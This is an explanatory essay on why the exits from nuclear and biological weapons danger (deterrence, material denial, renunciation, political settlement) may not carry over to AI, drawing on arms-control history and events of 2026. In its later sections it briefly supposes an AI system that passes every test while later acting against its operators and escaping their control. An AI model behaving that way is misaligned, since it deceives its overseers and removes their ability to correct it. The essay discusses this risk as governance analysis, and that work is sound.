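# Why the ways out of nuclear and biological weapons danger may not work for AI

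## How did nuclear and biological weapons become less dangerous, and what made that possible?

Nuclear weapons release the energy of splitting or fusing atoms, and biological weapons spread organisms or toxins that cause disease. Both became serious weapons of war in the 1940s, and for decades afterwards governments had good reason to fear a catastrophe from either, but none came. The United States and the Soviet Union never fired a nuclear weapon at each other during the Cold War and then cut their arsenals steeply, and almost every state agreed by treaty not to make biological weapons. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often take hope from this record that an acute danger can pass. How much hope it justifies depends on why the danger fell. Here, an *exit* is a lasting fall in the danger from a technology after a period of acute risk, and an *enabling condition* is a fact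 about the technology or its politics without which a given exit would probably have failed.

### The nuclear account

The first attempt to end the danger from nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials proposed giving up the monopoly. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, a board of consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended an international authority that would itself control the materials and plants nations could use to make bombs, and would rely less on inspecting what others held. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on the weapons first and discussion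 of checks afterwards. Neither government changed its position over the next six months, and by early 1947 the plan had no chance of being adopted.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call its failure overdetermined. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could have walked away with new intelligence and without giving anything up. Stalin would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to the Soviet state. Many American officials also had little desire for a deal, because they thought they needed the bomb to hold off Soviet armies in Europe and expected the American monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had too little high-grade uranium to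 catch up quickly, but it tested its first bomb in 1949.

In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, the superpowers came closer to nuclear conflict than at any other time, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. A few people in the White House and the Kremlin ran the crisis with little input from their bureaucracies, and they miscalculated more than once before finding a way out. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and in April 1963 the United States removed its own from Turkey under a secret agreement, according to the timeline in Global Zero's *The Cuban Missile Crisis*. The crisis also led to two modest measures in 1963: a direct line between the two capitals, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which limited its parties to underground nuclear tests.

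Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and states with them commit to pursuing disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty also promotes peaceful nuclear energy, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons.

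Meanwhile the superpowers had begun to negotiate limits on their own arsenals. According to the Arms Control Association, an American group that tracks and campaigns for such agreements, the talks began in November 1969 and produced their first two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors, later 100, which was far too few to stop a retaliatory strike. An interim agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of silos for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and capped launch tubes on submarines. It did not limit warheads, so both governments could keep adding them.

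Deep cuts came only as the Cold War was winding down. Under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors on each other's soil. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which they signed in July 1991, limited each to 6,000 long-range warheads under the treaty's counting rules. That autumn Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each publicly pledged further reductions without a treaty. By the Arms Control Association's figures, these pledges took an estimated 5,000 American and 13,000 Soviet short-range weapons out of deployment, though doubts remain about how fully Russia carried out its side. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus returned the warheads on their territory to Russia. New START, the last treaty in the series, lowered the cap on deployed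 strategic warheads to 1,550 a side.

### The biological account

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited biological warfare between states. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) explains that reservations reduced this in effect to a promise not to use biological weapons first, and that states remained free to develop and produce them. By the Second World War several major powers had programs, and Japan used biological weapons in China. President Richard Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons in November 1969, largely because his government saw little military use in them. Britain had by then proposed separating biological weapons from chemical ones, so that agreement on biological weapons would not have to wait for agreement on chemical weapons.

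The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975 and now has 189 parties. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, which covers even agents not yet invented. The convention has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. In 2001 the United States blocked a protocol that would have added verification, a way for parties to check that others comply. Without verification, the Soviet Union, a founding party, secretly ran a very large program for years. Even so, according to the Lieber Institute, the number of states under suspicion has fallen since the 1960s, and no state has used biological weapons in that time.

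### Four kinds of exit

Deterrence left nuclear weapons in place but made using them suicidal. It depended on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Deterrence probably helped keep the superpowers from war, but the Cuban Missile Crisis happened while it was in place, and we can't know how much of the outcome was luck.

Restricting access to materials helped keep nuclear weapons from spreading to new countries. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium, so governments set out to restrict and account for it. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the introduction to the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A determined government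 can still obtain fissile material. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has assembled around 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 30 more.

Renunciation is in theory the most complete way out, because it removes a weapon while the others only limit or guard it. Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), almost every country has renounced biological weapons, but there is no way to prove that all of them have complied. The largest nuclear reductions came from political settlement, which eases the dispute behind the weapons but is fragile because disputes can return.

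### How far the exits have held

New START expired on February 5, 2026, with nothing to replace it. In *Statement by the Secretary-General on the occasion of the expiration*, António Guterres (2026) said that no binding limits apply to the strategic arsenals of Russia and the United States for the first time in more than half a century. The two countries also lost the treaty's data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections, which Mishra (2026) counts among its protections against miscalculation in *UN chief warns of ‘grave moment’ as final US-Russia nuclear arms treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework, but Donald Trump turned him down.

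Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can adapt the superpower model of arms control to three nuclear peers.

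The NPT is in better shape, though not good shape. Its 2026 review conference ended in May without a consensus document, the third in a row to do so. The immediate cause was apparently that the United States insisted on mentioning Iran's nuclear program, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). In November Iranian legislators debated leaving the treaty, as reported in Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The treaty still legally binds its 191 parties, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out after the conference.

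The reduction in nuclear warheads is also partial and may be reversing. SIPRI puts the world total in January 2026 at 12,187, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these stockpiles held roughly 130 more warheads than a year earlier. The total has fallen since the end of the Cold War because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than states deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects that to change in the coming years.

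### What the exits needed

Two cases are weak evidence for general rules. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the early nuclear period is a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and they advise looking closely at moments within it. Reading both histories that way yields nine conditions.

| Enabling condition | The work it did | Exit that relied on it |
|---|---|---|
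| Little military value | Governments could give up the weapon without feeling weaker | Renunciation |
| Separable civilian use | States could keep the peaceful technology and forgo the weapon | Denial, renunciation |
| A scarce material | Control of one input gave control over who could build the weapon | Denial |
| Slow spread | Diplomats had years to respond before the next country was ready | Denial |
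| Checkable compliance | Each side could hope to catch cheating before it mattered | Political settlement |
| State ownership | The governments that signed treaties also held the weapons | All four |
| Few rivals | Two governments could settle most of the terms | Deterrence, political settlement |
| Mutual vulnerability | Beyond a certain point more weapons bought no advantage | Deterrence, political settlement |
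| Harm required a human decision | Threats and promises could influence whoever might order an attack | All four |

The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. The clearest comparison is for checkable compliance. In 1946, checking on the Soviet Union meant sending foreigners into the country, and the talks failed. By 1972, satellites could count missile silos, and the superpowers agreed to limit silos but not warheads, which satellites could not count. The evidence for mutual vulnerability comes from START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads. The Russian parliament made the treaty conditional on American approval of amendments to the ABM Treaty. The United States instead quit the ABM Treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect.

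The evidence that having few rivals matters comes mostly from recent failures. When Trump announced in 2018 that he would end the INF Treaty, he cited China's missiles as well as Russian violations. Perry World House names American concern about China's buildup, alongside the war in Ukraine, as a main obstacle to extending New START. The evidence that a weapon's military value matters comes from comparing the two weapons. American officials would not give up the atomic bomb without strict international controls, but a later administration gave up biological weapons without them.

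It is harder to test whether state ownership and human decision-making mattered, because both were present throughout and there is no case without them to compare. The argument that they did rests on reasoning: treaties bind governments, which owned every bomb, and deterrence works by frightening someone who can choose not to attack.

### When a missing condition matters

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over data. The computing power for this, supplied by specialized chips, is called *compute*, and running the finished model also requires it. Training produces the *model weights*, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run it. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. The dangers people worry about include misuse by attackers and *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its operators'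 intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. In July 2026, leading technologists warned that they could be close to automating AI research and that the resulting systems might advance beyond human understanding and control, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

Several of the nine conditions look doubtful for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that private firms do most of the development, that the barriers to entry are lower than they were for nuclear technology, and that compliance is harder to verify from outside. They also observe that AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau, whereas the value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state is sure it can retaliate. But they think today's great powers know more about each other than those of the 1940s did and have less sharply opposed interests, which should help with AI.

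A way out may still work for AI even if one condition is missing, because past exits sometimes managed without one. In 1972, satellites did much of the monitoring that inspectors could not. The 1991 withdrawals had no verification, but improving relations made up for its absence. The question for each condition is therefore what it did and whether something else could do the same for AI. For example, training a frontier model takes no uranium, but it does take large numbers of chips. If governments could track and restrict chips well enough, it would matter much less that AI needs no fissile material.

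The Biological Weapons Convention lasted without inspectors partly because most of its members had little to gain by cheating. A treaty can't rely on either inspection or weak incentives to cheat when armies badly want a technology and outsiders can't easily inspect it. Atomic energy was in that position in 1946.

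## Did states give up biological weapons because they had little military use?

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return, and one explanation is that the weapons had little military use. Victims take days to fall ill, bad weather can spoil an attack, nobody can be sure where the disease will stop, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads has a surer way to destroy a city. If this explanation is right, the renunciation of biological weapons is a poor guide to a technology that armies badly want. However, secret American tests had shown that the weapons could work on a very large scale, and the Soviet Union, which also had a nuclear arsenal, expanded its biological program after signing the treaty that banned it.

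### The 1969 review

Nixon's secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, asked for a review in the spring of 1969, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department guide to the documents. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, then ordered the agencies to study chemical and biological weapons together under National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59).

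In a top-secret summary for a meeting on October 30, the National Security Council staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They granted that biological weapons were cheap and that a small amount could infect a large area, but said commanders could not predict or confine the effects. Retaliating with them would also take too long, because the victim would have to notice the attack, strike back and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, the weapons would probably be redundant. The staff knew of no country that considered lethal biological weapons important to its security.

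The agencies considered whether the United States should keep a full arsenal, keep only weapons that usually sicken people without killing them, do only research for both attack and defense, or do only research for defense. In the National Security Council's minutes of the October 30 meeting, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, favored a full arsenal. Their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, said biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians. He also worried that a strict nuclear arms treaty might one day leave the country facing a Soviet biological arsenal it could not match. Vincent McRae of the White House science office thought commanders would rarely choose such weapons, because their effects were delayed and people's reactions to infection were so uncertain. When Kissinger asked whether countries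 could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, everyone agreed that they could.

The agencies' final report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), gave arguments for and against keeping lethal biological weapons. Keeping them might help deter others and would be a cheap hedge against surprises, especially since restarting production from scratch would take two or three years. The arguments against were that nobody could be certain of controlling the effects, that the United States did not need the weapons to deter a biological attack, and that keeping them would restrict its choices in arms control. In a footnote, the group qualified the point about control, saying tests so far suggested that users could control the agents in anything short of a strategic attack.

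By the time the National Security Council met on November 18, the military's resistance was weak. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, first defended the stockpile as an inexpensive deterrent. Later in the meeting he said the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and would like at least a small defensive research program. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, saw no clear value in being able to retaliate with biological weapons. Laird said biological weapons did not deter anyone and wanted to renounce them. He cared much more about saving the chemical weapons program, and complained that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare.

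A week later Nixon announced his decision. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States gave up every form of biological warfare and associated itself with the principles of the British draft treaty. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. He also kept biological research for defense, including any work on offensive methods that defense required. According to the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger had gone into the October meeting with advice that a research base and a standby factory would let the country return to production quickly. So before Nixon adopted the policy, his advisers had considered, at least on paper, how to reverse it.

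### Could the weapons have worked?

In his public statement, Nixon said that biological weapons had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on these weapons, calls those reasons demonstrably false in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), his review of Ed Regis's history of the American program. In extensive field trials, the agents had behaved fairly predictably under a wide range of conditions. None of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic.

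In 1964 the military carried out 20 tests in the Pacific, exposing caged monkeys on boats to infectious bacteria. In the largest test, the bacteria remained infectious over tens of miles. According to Tucker, this showed that an attack on a whole city's population was feasible.

The trials on monkeys suggest that biological weapons could work, and the officials of 1969 mostly believed that they could. The National Security Council staff accepted that a clandestine attack could kill large numbers of Americans, but they doubted that killing people in this way would help a president who already had nuclear weapons. The trials could not settle that question. They do undermine the staff's further argument that the weapons were unpredictable, so the case that the weapons had little military use rests mainly on their delayed effects and their redundancy alongside nuclear weapons.

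Tucker finds it more plausible that American planners feared biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this account, Nixon renounced them partly to persuade poorer countries, misleadingly, that the weapons had little military value and weren't worth the effort.

In an interview, Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, recalls visiting the army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick in 1963. He asked why the United States was producing anthrax, and an officer told him that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that this was the best possible reason to stop. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had nothing to gain from the arrival of a strategic weapon that anyone could buy. He knew Kissinger well from Harvard, and after the 1968 election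 he wrote papers for him making this argument.

There is much less evidence of deliberate deception. Officials called the weapons unreliable and redundant in top-secret papers that they did not expect any foreign government to read. In the November 18 minutes, several of them worry about public relations, but none proposes misleading poorer states about the value of the weapons. Nixon or Kissinger may have had the idea privately. Still, the documents suggest that most of the people involved believed what they said about the weapons' military value.

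Meselson's argument and the low-utility thesis are compatible, because a weapon's value depends on who has it. The United States had reason to want biological weapons eliminated both because they added little to its own power, given its thousands of nuclear warheads, and because they could have made a country without nuclear weapons much more powerful.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union had the same reasons to give up biological weapons but expanded its program instead. It had been working on them since 1928, and it signed the BWC in 1972. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that hid much of the weapons program behind ordinary biotechnology. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the program had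 existed.

Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), say the Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, lasted more than six decades and probably produced effective munitions. Most national programs they know of had fewer than 100 staff and never produced a working weapon. American intelligence agencies badly underestimated the Soviet program near the end of the Cold War.

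Cross and Carus call the Soviet program an anomaly and attribute it mainly to internal politics, bureaucracy and perceptions of threat. It is unclear whether the armed forces ever had a battlefield doctrine for the weapons, because little information survives about Soviet plans for using them. The program may have grown because powerful institutions wanted it to, whatever its military value. But Cross and Carus also cite Ken Alibek, a former scientist in the program, who distinguished nuclear weapons, which destroy things, from biological weapons, which cause mass casualties. Military planners who draw this distinction may well want both kinds of weapon.

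Either explanation undermines the hope that low military utility will lead states to disarm without inspections. Two nuclear superpowers looked at similar science within a few years of each other, and one closed its program while the other expanded. The number of states with offensive biological programs peaked in the late 1970s, at ten by Cross and Carus's count, after the Biological Weapons Convention had entered into force.

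### The rival explanations

Cost explains almost none of Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group estimated that the entire American biological program cost about $36 million a year and put the proposed budget for chemical warfare at $172 million. If Nixon had been looking for savings, he would have started with chemical weapons. The biological program's low cost was one of the arguments for keeping it.

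Protest did affect at least the timing of the decision. The group attributed the controversy over the chemical and biological programs to accidents in testing, transporting and storing the weapons, the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, new arms control proposals, and moves in Congress to impose restrictions. Tucker suggests that Nixon may have given up biological weapons to deflect criticism of the war while remaining free to modernize the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon considered more important. The minutes fit this reading well, since Laird wanted to separate the two programs in the public's mind and Nixon asked for a positive statement that would show leadership. But Mauroni notes that Congress and others kept treating the two kinds of weapon together, which held back the chemical program.

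But protest can't explain why Nixon chose to give up biological weapons in particular. Tear gas and herbicides were causing more trouble because American forces were using them, yet he kept both, along with nerve gas. The same officials reviewed all of these weapons in the same months and faced the same critics. The main difference was that the armed forces had a use for the weapons Nixon kept. This is the best evidence that states gave up biological weapons because they had little military use, and it is much better than any official's statement of his own motives.

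Moral aversion is harder to assess. Tucker believes that a deep human revulsion against poison and disease has helped keep countries from using biological weapons. But in the October meeting, Kissinger asked whether moral objections would rule out using them first even if the United States could hide what it had done, and Ronald Spiers of the State Department said he could imagine circumstances for first use. Revulsion seems to have influenced these officials mostly through the political damage it could cause. Laird told Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare, and the National Security Council staff judged the political damage from a full arsenal unacceptable when there was no military advantage to offset it.

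Nixon's decision on toxins, which are poisons made by living things, shows how this worked. His November statement did not mention them, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them. Meselson says in Statecraft's interview that he wrote Kissinger a paper with a section on the president's credibility, which quoted a journalist who had asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. Nixon gave up toxins in February 1970. Kissinger later told Meselson that this section was all that mattered to the president, and that nobody cared about toxins anyway. An embarrassing comparison in a newspaper would almost certainly not have made Nixon give up nuclear missiles.

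Cross and Carus argue that low military utility explains how states in general have treated biological weapons. Only about two dozen countries have had organized biological weapons programs since 1900, and Japan's attacks on China were the only large-scale use. They reason that more states would have built and used the weapons if they were useful. They think limited utility explains this record better than any taboo does, and that it also helps to explain the taboo, because governments are willing to sign treaties against weapons they don't want. They add that challenges to the norms against biological weapons have grown without any matching rise in the number of programs.

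Non-use does not show that a weapon lacks military value. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and few people would call nuclear weapons useless. The number of biological weapons programs is also uncertain, since Cross and Carus say that intelligence agencies can rarely detect a small covert one. They concede that states hide these programs partly to avoid the political damage of exposure, which suggests that the norm against them has some force. Some governments still find biological agents useful for assassination and sabotage, where delayed effects and deniability are advantages. Cross and Carus's broader claim still holds, but a more careful version is that large biological arsenals offered most governments too little military benefit to justify even moderate political damage.

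States could therefore give up biological weapons because the weapons had little military use, and politics prompted them to do so. Countries can also give up weapons that their armed forces value, but that takes longer. The United States kept a chemical arsenal for another two decades, until President George H. W. Bush ended the offensive program in anticipation of a global treaty. That treaty included inspections, which the BWC still lacks.

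### What armed forces want from AI

Cross and Carus warn against assuming that states will adopt a weapon just because technology has made it possible. They advise looking at what governments intend and what use they see in it. Looking at these is reassuring for biological weapons but worrying for AI, because the world's strongest armed forces have made clear that they want as much AI as they can get.

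In January 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". He told them to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. At a summit on military AI in Spain the next month, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not. That same winter the Pentagon fought with the AI company Anthropic over the company's limits on military uses of its models. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, roughly 40 times what the whole biological program cost in 1969, after adjusting for inflation.

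Hardly any of the 1969 case against biological weapons applies to AI. Biological weapons were slow, while commanders want AI largely because it is fast. Nuclear weapons made biological ones redundant, but AI improves a military's existing weapons, intelligence and logistics. The Joint Chiefs struggled to come up with a mission for biological weapons beyond deterrence and the capture of an island. The Pentagon has no such trouble finding uses for software that can read intercepted messages, find flaws in an enemy's networks or steer a drone when its radio link is jammed.

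So the biological precedent gives little reason to expect states to renounce military AI as a whole, but more reason to expect them to renounce particular uses. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his generals could do without, while the United States continued its work in microbiology, including some military research on disease.

Some uses of AI look similar. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders lose little by such a promise, since few of them want to hand that decision to a machine. States might also lose little by giving up cyberweapons that copy themselves between networks and cannot be recalled, because such a weapon could damage the country that released it. People had the same fear about contagious disease, but it would be better founded for these cyberweapons than it was for the American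 biological arsenal of 1969.

Meselson's argument also applies to AI. If an AI system let a small group do damage that only a great power can do now, the great powers would have a selfish reason to stop it from spreading. The argument is strongest for abilities that add little to what those powers already have. Help with making biological weapons is an example, since it is of little use to states that have renounced them. The argument is weaker for hacking, because the great powers' own intelligence agencies want to get better at it.

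Even if a government gives up only a narrow use of AI because it decides the use isn't worth having, a rival may secretly decide otherwise, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The first government can tolerate this risk if cheating would gain the rival little, as the United States could in 1969 with its nuclear arsenal intact. It would be much less willing to tolerate the risk for a use of AI that could decide a war.

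Loss of control is the hardest danger to fit into this pattern. An uncontrollable AI has even less military value than anthrax, in the sense that no general wants a weapon that ignores orders. But the officials of 1969 thought they could see the drawbacks of biological weapons in advance. An AI system that will one day act against its operators may pass every test until then, and may be the best planner or codebreaker they have. An army would give up a system it knew to be uncontrollable, but it would probably keep one that had worked well so far, especially if it believed a rival was about to deploy something better.

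## Can AI's commercial uses be separated from its dangerous ones?

A government that wants to give up only the dangerous uses of a technology must be able to tell them from the useful ones. This was difficult with nuclear technology from the start, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make the explosive core of a bomb. Governments still sold reactors to one another for decades while trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, with considerable success at both. Civilian nuclear power is therefore the closest nuclear precedent for AI, which is also *dual-use*, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses.

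### The Atoms for Peace bargain

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed helping countries with civilian nuclear technology and creating an international agency to help keep that technology out of weapons. The agency, the IAEA, was founded in 1957. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear development acceptable despite its risks, draw public attention away from the bomb and shape the emerging world order.

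The NPT turned the exchange into a general rule. States without nuclear weapons forgo the bomb and accept the IAEA's accounting and inspections, known as *safeguards*, and in return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV. The political scientist Nicholas Miller notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that this right can cover the enrichment and reprocessing plants that produce fissile material. Critics have called the right a giant loophole, and Iran relied on it to justify its enrichment.

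Safeguards worked as well as they did partly because inspectors can measure enrichment. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, weapons designers want around 90, and the IAEA classifies anything at 20 percent or above as highly enriched. An inspector can take a sample, measure the percentage, weigh the stock and compare the results with the operator's records. If a government says it is making ordinary reactor fuel and the sample comes back at 60 percent, it has to explain the discrepancy.

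Inspectors can only make it likely that other governments will find out in time to react if a country starts making material for a bomb. They can't stop the country from making it. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, and a country that has enriched uranium to 5 percent has already done most of the work of reaching 90 percent. Power reactors also produce plutonium as they run, and a reprocessing plant can separate it for fuel or for a bomb.

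### Civilian help and the Indian bomb

The bargain went badly with India. Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States followed in February 1956 with 21 tons of heavy water to run it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The design of the reactor, called CIRUS, was ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium. India had promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but the deal predated the IAEA and its inspectors. In 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with CIRUS plutonium and described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The main exporting countries responded by forming a group to tighten the rules on nuclear sales.

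*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks innocuous, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, his later book, *Atomic Assistance*, draws on American aid to Iran before 1979, Soviet aid to Libya, and European and Brazilian exports to Iraq.

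Miller got a more comforting result by studying nuclear power programs instead of cooperation agreements. Countries that were running or building power reactors were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, or to get them if they tried. He grants that a power program makes a bomb technically easier to build. But it also gives foreign intelligence agencies purchases to follow and sites to watch, and it makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions. Foreign governments created most of these restraints because they feared that power programs would lead to bombs, so Miller suggests that their fear helped keep this from happening.

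Both findings can be true. A country can use a research reactor and a generation of trained scientists however it likes, while a power station usually ties it to foreign suppliers for decades. This suggests that the bargain worked best where the recipient kept needing the supplier. The success of any plan to offer AI on similar terms may therefore depend on whether recipients would keep needing the supplier too.

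### When can states agree to limit a dual-use technology?

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, yet states have managed to limit many of them. *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 study of 24 technologies, uses two properties to try to explain why states succeed with some and fail with others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the two look different, whether engineers develop and deploy them differently, and how quickly a government could convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

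Cheating is hard to detect when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, so states need closer inspections. Those inspections are more dangerous to the host when the technology is also used throughout its military and economy, because inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles after 1970: treaties with various kinds of monitoring | Warships: treaties without inspections |
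| **Military use is hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: repeated talks and no treaty |

Long-range missiles became easier to control once they were easier to tell apart from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the end of the decade the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. In the talks of the 1970s the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but its analysts couldn't yet tell which rockets were weapons. That makes it harder to credit the change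 to better satellites, as historians often do.

Warships are easy to recognize, but navies and merchants use ships for almost everything, and no naval power wanted foreign inspectors in its shipyards. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 therefore limited tonnage without inspections. Ordinary intelligence gathering was enough to monitor compliance, because a shipbuilder could not easily hide heavy armor and large guns.

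Nuclear technology has the opposite combination. Civilian and military programs look alike until a late stage, but the technology has few uses and is mostly separate from everything else, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but the only secrets they mentioned were nuclear. They also saw an advantage in inspections, which would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

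Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination, a technology with many uses whose military versions are hard to recognize, a "dead zone" for arms control. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and from the 1970s both armies and businesses came to rely on satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American forces. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed, although the same two governments agreed to intrusive missile inspections in the INF Treaty of 1987. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification.

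### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control its military uses to fail. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one from outside, and any sign of its purpose will be deep in its code, so checking its purpose would require access to its inner workings. But armed forces and companies are putting AI into so many other things that a government would fear this access could expose its weapons or its industry's best products. Vaynman and Volpe think this fear could block an agreement even between rivals who both want one.

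AI's commercial and dangerous uses may be even harder to separate than those of spacecraft. The same model can find software security flaws for an engineer who will fix them or an intruder who will exploit them. The line between military and civilian use hardly matters for the risk of losing control of AI, since a system sold to run an office could escape its operators' control.

Still, the prediction deserves less confidence than Vaynman and Volpe give it. Their data exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, yet they describe AI as an enabling technology for other capabilities. Their dead zone contains only five cases, and they report no attempt at an agreement for one of them, motor vehicles. A technology's place can also change, as when missiles became easier to recognize and spacecraft harder, each within about a decade.

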